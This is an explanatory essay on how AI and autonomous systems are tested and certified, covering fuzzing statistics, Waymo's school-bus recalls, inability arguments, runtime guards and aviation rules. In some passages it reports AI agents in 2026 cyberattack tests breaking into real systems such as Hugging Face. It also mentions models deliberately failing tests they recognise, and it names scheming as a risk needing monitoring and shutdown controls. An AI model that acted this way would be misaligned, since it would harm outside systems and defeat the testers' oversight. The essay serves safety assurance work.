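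The methods of analysis are also inadequate. Suppose testers place two posts barely further apart than a vehicle's width, and the vehicle drives between them. Its software may have measured the gap correctly, or it may have failed to detect one of the posts. To tell which, testers need to see what the software registered as well as what the vehicle did. They also need a measure of how many of the possible situations their tests have covered. Harel and colleagues consider the number of miles driven inadequate for this.

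Engineers have no agreed way to combine conventional programs with learned components. They can easily turn a requirement like "switch off at 80 degrees" into a working part, but it is much less clear how to use it in a component that learns from examples of overheating.

The proposed remedies include shared libraries of objects and situations, better test equipment, and tools that detect unexpected behaviour automatically. The detection tools may be the hardest to build, because an automated test checks for outcomes that somebody listed, and few people are watching for anything else when computers run most of the simulations. Harel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned readers of one of his programs that "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". Harel's group thinks people should run a system even after proving it correct, partly because watching it can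 change their minds about what it should do.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A test that reveals a new behaviour proves that the system can behave that way. The developers can then look for the cause and change the design. The record of discoveries also contains information about behaviour that hasn't appeared yet.

Suppose a team runs a delivery robot 10,000 times under similar conditions and sorts everything surprising it does into kinds. Some kinds appear repeatedly, but 12 appear exactly once. Now take any single run out of the record and ask whether the other 9,999 contain the same kind of behaviour. They do unless the run was one of those 12. For a randomly chosen run, the chance that the others gave no warning of it is therefore 12 in 10,000. The next run is in almost the same position, so

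chance of a new kind on the next run ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (runs) = 12 / 10,000 = 0.0012.

This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which statisticians and ecologists use to judge how many animals in a forest belong to species missing from their sample. At this rate, the team should expect to wait about 830 runs for another new kind. The estimate is rough, because the 12 could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance. If every kind had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, even though new kinds could still remain.

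A standard formula estimates the number of unseen kinds from the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice. If 12 kinds were seen once and six were seen twice, it gives 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 unseen kinds. Statisticians treat this estimate as a lower bound, since the record may contain no trace of very rare kinds.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these methods to *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds software many partly random inputs. He ran a fuzzer for a week on a widely used program for reading images. He treated each distinct combination of the path taken through the program's code and whether the program crashed as a "species".

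| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

The estimated chance that the fuzzer's next input would find a new path had fallen almost tenfold, though someone who looked only at the time since the last discovery might think that new paths were becoming more common. Since no input had yet crashed the program, a crash would also have been something new, so the chance that the next input would cause one was no greater than the chance that it would find a new path. After a week and 973 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths and no crashes.

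Böhme answers Dijkstra's remark that testing can't show the absence of bugs by arguing that it can show their absence with a certain likelihood. In the terms used earlier, this supports "very probably will not" but not "cannot". The likelihood also applies only to inputs that this fuzzer could generate, and an attacker who builds an image by hand isn't limited to those.

The method assumes that conditions stay the same, but in one case in Böhme's data they changed. Ten minutes into the run, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the program's statements, and a related formula predicted 71.7% after another five minutes. The fuzzer reached 83.3% because it uses earlier results to choose later inputs, so its search had changed. A team that repairs its robot after each surprise also changes what it is sampling, so strictly speaking it should start a new count after each repair.

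The answer also depends on how finely people sort what they observe. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied wrist and body sensors that recognise activities such as walking. Sorting one set of recordings by activity alone gave 14 categories. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of the recordings fell into categories with fewer than five examples. The right division depends on which differences affect the system's mistakes, which developers often don't know in advance.

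A probability of 0.0012 also doesn't measure how bad the next surprise will be, which could be a harmless hum or an injury to someone's foot. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each category by its consequences, but it is difficult to know the consequences of a kind of behaviour nobody has seen. In *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, Baez and Noller (2025) study software that leaks information through differences in its behaviour, and use the largest differences found so far to estimate the risk of a larger one. This could help wherever severity can be measured as a quantity, such as the force of a collision, but a new kind of harm may not fit the same scale as the old ones.

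### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, learned of this from the media. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. From that mileage and its discussions with Waymo, the agency concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before.

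In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted that December, Waymo explained why its cars sometimes failed to keep waiting for school buses. The cars had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, and it had been there for some time without causing this problem. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, so the car drove on.

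Each part had a sensible purpose, but the combination caused the trouble, as it did with the self-driving vehicle that stuttered beside a concrete barrier. The 100 million miles were driven on earlier software, so they gave little warning. At two million miles a week, the fleet covered perhaps 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November, when Waymo finished installing a correction. During those weeks its cars received 12 citations related to the behaviour, and Waymo reported no collisions.

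Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The company believed its corrections were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). This decision was questionable by van de Poel's conditions, under which experimenters should be willing to stop and give vulnerable people extra protection.

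In another incident, on the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up children. It then prompted a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car from a distance, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the assistant answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

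If that account is right, the November correction probably couldn't have prevented this. It dealt with cars that wrongly prioritised getting out of the way, whereas this car acted on a wrong answer from a human. The forbidden behaviour therefore has at least two causes. A repair can remove one, but the claim that the cars won't pass stopped school buses has to cover all of them.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta six. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the correction was inadequate.

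Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. That is encouraging, but a violation can lead to a citation only if a person or a camera on the bus records it, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

Waymo has since found another problem of this general kind. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop, and the company restricted operation in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent correction.

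### Tests that weren't sealed off

Waymo's engineers knew that their cars were on real roads, but in several cybersecurity tests in 2026, developers were wrong about where their AI agents were operating. They assumed that nothing the agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, did would reach the outside world. The tests measured how well the agents could break into computers.

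In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also entered real outside systems during such tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

"Nothing in this test can affect anything outside it" is an absence claim and needs the same support as any other. It should be easier to establish than one about the agents, because the test computers are ordinary machines whose connections engineers can list and block. But even if the test is perfectly sealed and everything in it is simulated, a model that treats its target as simulated is right, and the testers still don't know how it would act if the target were real.

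### Arguing from failed attempts

Some developers use tests to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers have to look for abilities in this way because they train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover afterwards what it can do. Goemans and colleagues provide a template for assurance cases that helps developers argue that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

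An *inability argument* usually has this form:

1. To cause the harm, the model would have to complete certain tasks.
2. If it could complete them, the testers' attempts to make it do so would have succeeded.
3. The attempts failed.
4. So the model cannot cause the harm.

The logic is sound, and the first and third premises are often easy to support. Nearly all the doubt concerns the second. The testers may have given the model poor instructions or too little time, or not connected it to the right tools. Lee and colleagues point out that different prompts or *fine-tuning* (further training on a small set of examples) can qualitatively change a model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test might also fail deliberately. And if another company maintains the model, the model may change without the people who made the argument knowing.

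The claim that a model cannot plan a cyberattack is broader than the claim that a car will not pass a stopped school bus. The claim about the car concerns what it does in traffic, while the claim about the model covers anything anyone could get it to do, with any prompt and any attached software, including methods not yet invented. Failed attempts show only that particular testers, using particular methods, have not seen the model plan an attack.

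An argument that a model can't do something is stronger when the model fails by a wide margin. If it can't complete even the simplest steps of an attack after experts have spent weeks helping it, a slightly better prompt probably won't make it dangerous. The reasoning is similar to that for a safety margin on a beam, but it is less reliable because difficulty isn't a single quantity like weight. A model may fail at something people find easy and succeed at something they find hard. The argument also has to be made again for each new model, and for the same model when better tools appear.

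Developers can sometimes use a system's design instead to show that it can't do something. The runway-detecting network that Valentin and colleagues studied outputs only the positions of some points in an image, so it can't send an email, and nobody needs to test whether it can. A general-purpose model that can write and run programs has no such restriction. Developers can no longer argue that the models that broke into real systems in 2026 are unable to do so.

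### When the conditions of use differ from the test

Trial and error works best when a system will face conditions like those in which people tested it. *Distribution shift* is a systematic difference between the test conditions and the ones the system later faces. Byrnes accepts that developers don't need a deep understanding of a system if they can run unlimited, low-stakes tests of exactly what they care about. He argues that such tests are impossible for the AI he has in mind, which could run companies by itself for years. No safe test can reproduce a world in which millions of such systems invent new technologies and have a real chance to seize power permanently.

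He compares this with the instruments that his former colleagues built for a probe to the Sun's corona. The engineers could test them for heat and radiation in advance, but the instruments had to work the first time they entered the corona. He thinks the tests were useful because the engineers understood the instruments well enough to predict from the results how they would perform there.

One possible answer is that AI will improve gradually, so each new system will differ only slightly from the one before. Byrnes replies that if someone fears a nuclear bomb of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere, testing one a tenth as large, and then one a fifth as large, would not remove the danger. This analogy is persuasive if the tests show only whether the atmosphere ignited. If physicists also measured how the air heated up and knew how ignition depends on temperature, they could learn a lot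 from the small tests. But they could do so only because they understood ignition, which supports Byrnes's main point.

One reader who discussed his argument broadly agreed with it about future systems but explained why others might not. Much of the safety work on current chatbots consists of writing down how a model should behave in many situations, and the document gets longer as models become more capable. People who see this every day may trust the trend more than an abstract argument that the future will be different.

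Another reader thought Byrnes was asking too much of engineering, and that developers could aim for a 99.99% success rate on a narrow task, such as a single response from a language model. This wouldn't solve every problem of large AI systems, just as good vehicle engineering doesn't solve every problem caused by traffic, but it would help.

Byrnes answered that this was like having an excellent plan for cars that stay on a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 kilometres per hour. Even one such car could fail at high speed in cold rain, so traffic isn't the only difficulty. He distinguishes *reliability*, doing a specific thing in a specific situation, from *robustness*, continuing to do it when the situation changes. He thinks language models can become very reliable, but says that despite years of work, nobody has built one that users can't trick into breaking its rules.

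The second reader's proposal is reasonable when someone can keep the conditions narrow, and many useful machines could operate that way. Byrnes is right that success on the track is weak evidence about a system that will leave it. How much this matters depends on the consequences of the first failure. When Waymo's cars passed school buses, no one was hurt and the company could still change the software, so it can learn from those failures. Trial and error reveals a danger by letting it happen at least once, so it can't protect people from a failure that would leave them unable to correct the system afterwards.

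## Certifying limits around a system that is only partly understood

Engineers can prevent some failures entirely without understanding the part of the system that would cause them. They certify a simple guard that limits what that part can do, and they make no claims about the part itself.

Suppose a neural network steers a drone over a farm, and the owner wants to claim that the drone will not leave the farm. Nobody can say what the network will do in every situation. The engineers add a guard that reads the drone's position from a conventional navigation system and compares it with a map of the boundary. If the drone gets too close, the guard hands control to a conventional autopilot, which stops it. The drone can't fly faster than 20 metres per second, the guard takes up to a second to react, and the autopilot can slow the drone by 4 metres per second each second. The drone therefore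 stops within

20 × 1 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 70 metres.

A guard that takes control 80 metres from the boundary leaves ten metres for errors in the measured position. As with the warehouse buffer, the calculation holds whether the network is trained well or badly, and even if an attacker controls it, provided that the network can't interfere with the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby use a similar "geofence" as their example of a guard that engineers can fully assure, and mention that an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft endorses the approach.

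This claim is narrow, since the drone may still hit a barn inside the farm. Engineers also have to choose limits that are easy to measure. For example, nuclear plants set bounds on pressure, temperature and flow, which need much less sensing than a detailed picture of the core. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls the region of safe operation within such limits a *viability domain*.

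A guard also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. A drone can hover, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a crash, and an airliner can't stop in the air. The check and the response are extra parts that can fail, so they need their own hazard analysis.

### How much to trust the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of designs. At one end, which they call the dependability perspective, the safety argument gives the learned component no credit at all and relies entirely on the guard. At the other end, the trustworthiness perspective, it relies entirely on the learned component. Most practical designs for a self-driving car would fall somewhere between. The main options differ in what a certifier could rely on:

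| Design | Basis for assurance |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and learned control, no guard | None that meets the dependability standard |
| A guard checks the car's actions against the same learned picture of the road | None, because an error in the picture misleads the guard too |
| The guard has its own learned perception and its own picture | None, because either picture could be the wrong one |
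| Two different learned perception systems build one shared picture, and a guard checks actions against it | Weak, from the differences between the two systems |
| Any of the first, second or fourth designs, plus a backup guard with conventional software and sensing | The backup guard |

Nuclear plants already combine an operational control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that steps in if conditions drift too far, and a shutdown system that stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full standard of assurance. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

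A car could work the same way. Its learned components would handle nearly everything, and a crude but certified emergency brake would be the last resort. The developers would then need only modest evidence about the learned components, enough to show that they won't trigger the brake so often that nobody wants to ride in the car.

Developers of general-purpose AI models had barely adopted this approach by late 2024. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards or layered defences in the corporate and national safety frameworks they examined, apart from the guaranteed safe AI proposal. The frameworks relied on testers trying to provoke bad behaviour and developers then training the same model further. This can improve the model, but the whole system's safety still depends on the model, which is the part people understand least.

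### What a second check is worth

A guard that sometimes fails can still help, but its value depends on when it fails. The rate at which dangerous errors get past it is

(rate of component errors) × (chance that the guard misses an error, given that the component has made one).

Suppose the component errs dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the guard fails in one situation in 1,000. If the situations where the component errs are no harder than others for the guard, the two failures are independent, and the combined rate is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or once in a million hours. If the guard instead fails in a tenth of the situations where the component errs, the combined rate is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or once in 10,000 hours, which is 100 times as high. The guard could have the same average score in ordinary tests in both cases, because the component errs in so few ordinary situations.

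Engineers could try to measure the guard's performance on the component's actual errors. By the classical rule, the guard must catch about 3,000 errors in a row before they can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. If the component makes one error per 1,000 hours, that takes three million hours. Testing the whole system for the same three million hours would support the one-in-a-million claim directly, so splitting the system in two saves no testing. Replaying known errors in a simulator is faster, but it shows only how the guard handles errors like those already found.

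### Programs that failed together

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known experiment on whether separately developed programs fail independently. Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification for a simplified missile defence problem. After each version passed an acceptance test, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

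Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many inputs as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Some programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult points of geometry, even though they had written different code. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities also found many more shared failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

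Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained mathematically in 1985 that this should happen because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose that one hour in 100 contains a hard situation, and that a component and its guard each fail in a tenth of those hours and never otherwise. Tested alone, each would fail once in 1,000 hours on average. But the component fails only in hard hours, when the guard also has a one in ten chance of failing. They therefore fail together once in 10,000 hours on average, although neither affects the other.

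Learned components probably share hard cases too, especially if their developers trained them on similar data. In San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who ended up beneath a self-driving Cruise car. The car then dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby, who describe the accident, doubt that any training set would have included such a scene, so a second network might not have done better. They accept that different systems working together are generally more reliable than one, but know of no feasible way to show how much more reliable they are in a particular case.

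A guard simple enough to be fault-free avoids much of this problem, because whether it contains a fault doesn't depend on how hard the situation is. If engineers can justify 99% confidence that the guard has no relevant fault, they can assume that a faulty guard would miss everything and still get 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one failure in 100,000 hours, compared with one in 10,000 for the guard that shares the component's hard cases. This calculation requires doubts about the guard to be independent of doubts about the component. "Fault" must also include mistakes in what the engineers asked the guard to do, such as giving a drone guard the wrong map, which would let the drone leave the farm even if the guard's code were perfect.

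### Guards that have to see

The drone's guard needs only the drone's position, but a car's guard also needs the positions of the road, other vehicles and pedestrians, which conventional software can estimate only crudely. If the guard relies on the car's learned perception system and that system misses a pedestrian, the guard will allow the car to drive straight at them.

Detecting an obstacle is also not enough to avoid it. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then alternated between the two, and later switched to a bicycle, to no definite label, and back to a bicycle. Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on its predictions would have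 had no predicted collision to act on.

A guard with simple radar and automatic brakes needs no learned perception, but it covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing automatic brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions. Self-driving taxis have also obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco dozens of times without hitting anything. However, a car has only a few possible emergency responses, mainly braking and swerving, so a guard may not need to recognise every kind of danger if it can tell when one of these responses is needed.

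The guard must also avoid needless interventions. Suppose it checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so the car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours. If the learned component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, the car will brake needlessly about 36 times for each dangerous error. Engineers can make the guard less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers.

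One proposed answer is to combine different kinds of sensor carefully. Uber's software gave priority to one sensor and then another, which helped to cause the changing labels. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer software that keeps a single model of the surroundings, predicts from it what each sensor should detect next, and investigates any large mismatch. If a vehicle ahead suddenly vanishes, for example, the software could infer that an undetected vehicle may be hiding it, look for that vehicle and change lanes.

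This gives the car a continuous check during operation, which can catch errors that no test anticipated. It doesn't catch errors that the prediction and the sensors share. If the software can't detect white trucks against clouds, the truck will be missing from both the prediction and the observation, so the two will match. A different type of sensor might detect the truck, but engineers again have to show that the two sensors don't fail together.

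### Narrow conditions and wider certificates

Restricting where a system operates can make a simple guard sufficient. A driverless shuttle on its own track needs far less perception than one that shares a street. Speed matters as well. Suppose a car's guard takes half a second to react and the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second each second on a dry road, or 3 on a wet one. The guard must detect an obstacle at least this far ahead:

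| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 16 m | 26 m |
| 110 km/h | 93 m | 171 m |

A regulator could first allow the car to drive at 40 km/h on dry roads, where a short-range sensor is enough, and widen the certificate as evidence accumulates. The table shows why the regulator would need to reassess the whole claim at each new stage. A sensor that works reliably out to 100 metres is enough for higher speeds or for wet roads, but not for both. Similarly, the warehouse buffer could stop a heavier cart or a faster one, but not a cart that was both.

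Each stage can also provide evidence for the next, as in the bootstrapping used for airliners. The guard's interventions are especially useful evidence because they happen much more often than accidents. In the earlier example, a small fleet would have about ten dangerous component errors in its first 10,000 hours. If the guard misses a tenth of them, about one would get through, which is an early warning that the component and the guard don't fail independently. A guard that misses only one in 1,000 would let through about one error per hundred such periods. However, slow driving on dry roads reveals little about how either part performs at speed in the rain.

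Bloomfield and Rushby suggest fitting a car with several backup guards, each for a narrow set of conditions that they call a *micro-ODD*, after the industry's term "operational design domain". A guard for dense traffic might use radar and emergency braking, while one for motorways could use cameras to look further ahead and slow the car more gently. Each guard could then be simpler and raise fewer false alarms. But the car also needs a detector that identifies the current conditions and selects the right guard, and a mistake by the detector could disable the protection when the car needs it. They think the detector might be simple enough to assure, possibly without any AI. That seems plausible for telling a motorway from a car park, but less so for telling a damp road from an icy one.

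### Checking the decision-maker's understanding

Even when a system is well guarded, someone must decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a finished assurance case no longer shows that anyone understands the system. Developers are under pressure to release quickly, and AI tools can produce a coherent case that no person has thought through.

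The first of the two proposed documents, an *Understanding Basis*, extends the assurance case. Whoever writes it has to show that the argument is logically sound, that evidence supports it, and that its simplifications are accurate enough for the decision. They also have to show that the argument agrees with what other fields know, or explain why it doesn't.

In the second, a *Personal Understanding Statement*, the decision-maker claims to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. They should be able to explain each of these, follow the reasoning, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and say how to revise it. In one proposed test, the decision-maker has to find the flaw in a plausible argument from an AI tool. Decision-makers may defer to experts on details if they justify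 doing so. They also list what they don't understand and state whether the decision depends on it.

Four of the paper's authors tried the method over 12 weeks by playing roles at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wanted an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The team began with a published safety argument from Google DeepMind that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals of its own.

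The argument didn't transfer to RobotCorp. It depended on oversight that exists inside Google, which a customer doesn't get with the model. It also concerned severe harm, which reviewers had taken to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team therefore added monitoring of the agent's code and ways to shut down affected robots, and required a new check whenever the model changed. They also stopped trying to approve deployment, and decided only whether to keep investing in controls and evidence that might justify it later.

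That was a sensible result, and the method helped the team reach it. For example, the team compared the case with guidance on disloyal employees and found that the case left out the possibility of the AI influencing staff. But the team designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding without running them, so nobody knows whether they can distinguish real understanding from a good performance. The team also did not analyze how much confidence the case deserved, and it had no evidence yet that the new controls work. One serious remaining doubt was whether the AI could act faster than its overseers could respond.

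The trial also had no second team making the same decision with an ordinary assurance case, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new documents. Barrett and colleagues raise another problem for large organisations, where a chief executive may defer to a technical director, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. They don't yet have criteria for deciding when such a chain is good enough.

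### Six conditions for partial understanding

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, starts from computer security, where attackers look for whatever the defenders have failed to understand. No one fully understands a large system, so Dykstra asks what would make partial understanding an acceptable basis for action and gives six necessary conditions. Applied to an AI agent that repairs a security flaw in a program, they require the following:

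- *Bounded scope and explicit assumptions:* the record states which behaviour the tests covered and what the repair takes for granted.
- *Inspectable evidence:* reviewers can examine the changed code and the test results without relying on the agent's summary.
- *Assigned responsibility:* a particular person or role accepts the evidence and the remaining uncertainty.
- *Visible residual unknowns:* the record lists what nobody tested or could explain.
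- *Actionability:* the reviewer has the information, time and authority to reject or reverse the change.
- *Temporal maintenance:* people reconsider the evidence when the program, the agent or its surroundings change.

Dykstra adds that the agent shouldn't control the evidence about its own work. If it writes both the repair and the tests, a pass may show only that it made the same mistake twice. A second AI model with the same instructions, tools and data gives redundancy but little independence. Knight and Leveson found the same problem in programs written by people.

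The last condition would have been useful at Waymo before a software release changed its cars' predictions and disrupted their behaviour around stopped school buses. A rule that such a release invalidates the earlier evidence would have given engineers a reason to retest that behaviour. But they would still have had to work out that a change in prediction could affect it, and Dykstra says that methods for finding which claims a change affects remain largely unspecified.

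Dykstra suggests that auditors deliberately change a system, for instance by updating a software library or removing a source of data, and measure how long it takes to flag the affected claims. That would be a good experiment, but the paper doesn't report anyone trying it. It is also an open question how to measure whether an organisation meets the six conditions. Without a way to do so, a company could fill in the forms and learn very little. Dykstra says explicitly that the conditions don't guarantee security or eliminate dangers that nobody has thought of.

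Both proposals can make it harder to approve a system based on an argument nobody has followed, and easier to see when the right decision is to grant a narrower permission or to refuse. They still don't supply the missing argument that a system will not do something.

### What regulators accept in 2026

European aviation rules for learned components are still unfinished. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels. Level 0 systems process information without influencing decisions. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems make decisions or act under human oversight. Level 3 systems may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

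In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, which respond to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA's guidance did not cover Level 3 until June 2026, in a consultation draft that also added reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

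Manufacturers don't have to wait for the final rules, because regulators can write a *special condition*, an extra set of requirements for a design feature that existing rules don't cover. EASA's 2023 roadmap reports that certification projects were already using its guidance in this way. *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a consultation text from the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, sets out a special condition that draws on EASA's Level 1 guidance.

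The evidence EASA expects falls between the two ends of Bloomfield and Rushby's spectrum. Applicants must show that the system performs its function safely within declared operating conditions. They also need robustness tests, monitoring in service, a link to the aircraft's safety assessment, and controls on how they collect, select and label data. EASA accepts that requirements may not fully describe how a learned component behaves, but says that using AI cannot lower safety expectations.

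EASA applies reasoning similar to that behind a guarded design to the software tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if an independent check fully verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the organisation must qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This rule works well for an AI tool that drafts a maintenance plan, because an engineer can check the plan before anyone uses it. There is much less time to check the output of a network that guides an aircraft during landing.

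EASA's suggested questions for applicants also overlap with Dykstra's conditions. They cover what the system should not be used for, who remains responsible, how a person can override it, and how the operator will detect changes in the data or unexpected behaviour. They also cover what expertise the regulator needs. Barrett and colleagues would go further and require the official who signs the certificate to demonstrate understanding.

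Critics see gaps in this approach. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about an aircraft's operation into evidence about the network inside it. This matters for a staged certificate because a developer who can't trace the limit "daylight approaches only" to particular training data and tests can't tell what has to change when the certificate extends to dusk. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can follow. The association argues that calling a system AI doesn't justify accepting less understanding or control.

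American road rules require much less of this work before approval. Manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls afterwards. The standards mostly test what a vehicle does. Bloomfield and Rushby report that one standard, which NHTSA finalised in 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. A car can pass a braking test even if nobody can explain how its software recognises an obstacle.

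Local permission can add another limit. Cruise lost its licence to operate in San Francisco after the accident there, though its poor initial response probably contributed. Permission that authorities can grant for one city and later withdraw is a rough form of staged certificate. But unless they also require evidence in advance, it protects people from a particular failure only after that failure has occurred. EASA does require such evidence, which delays systems that might turn out to be safe.
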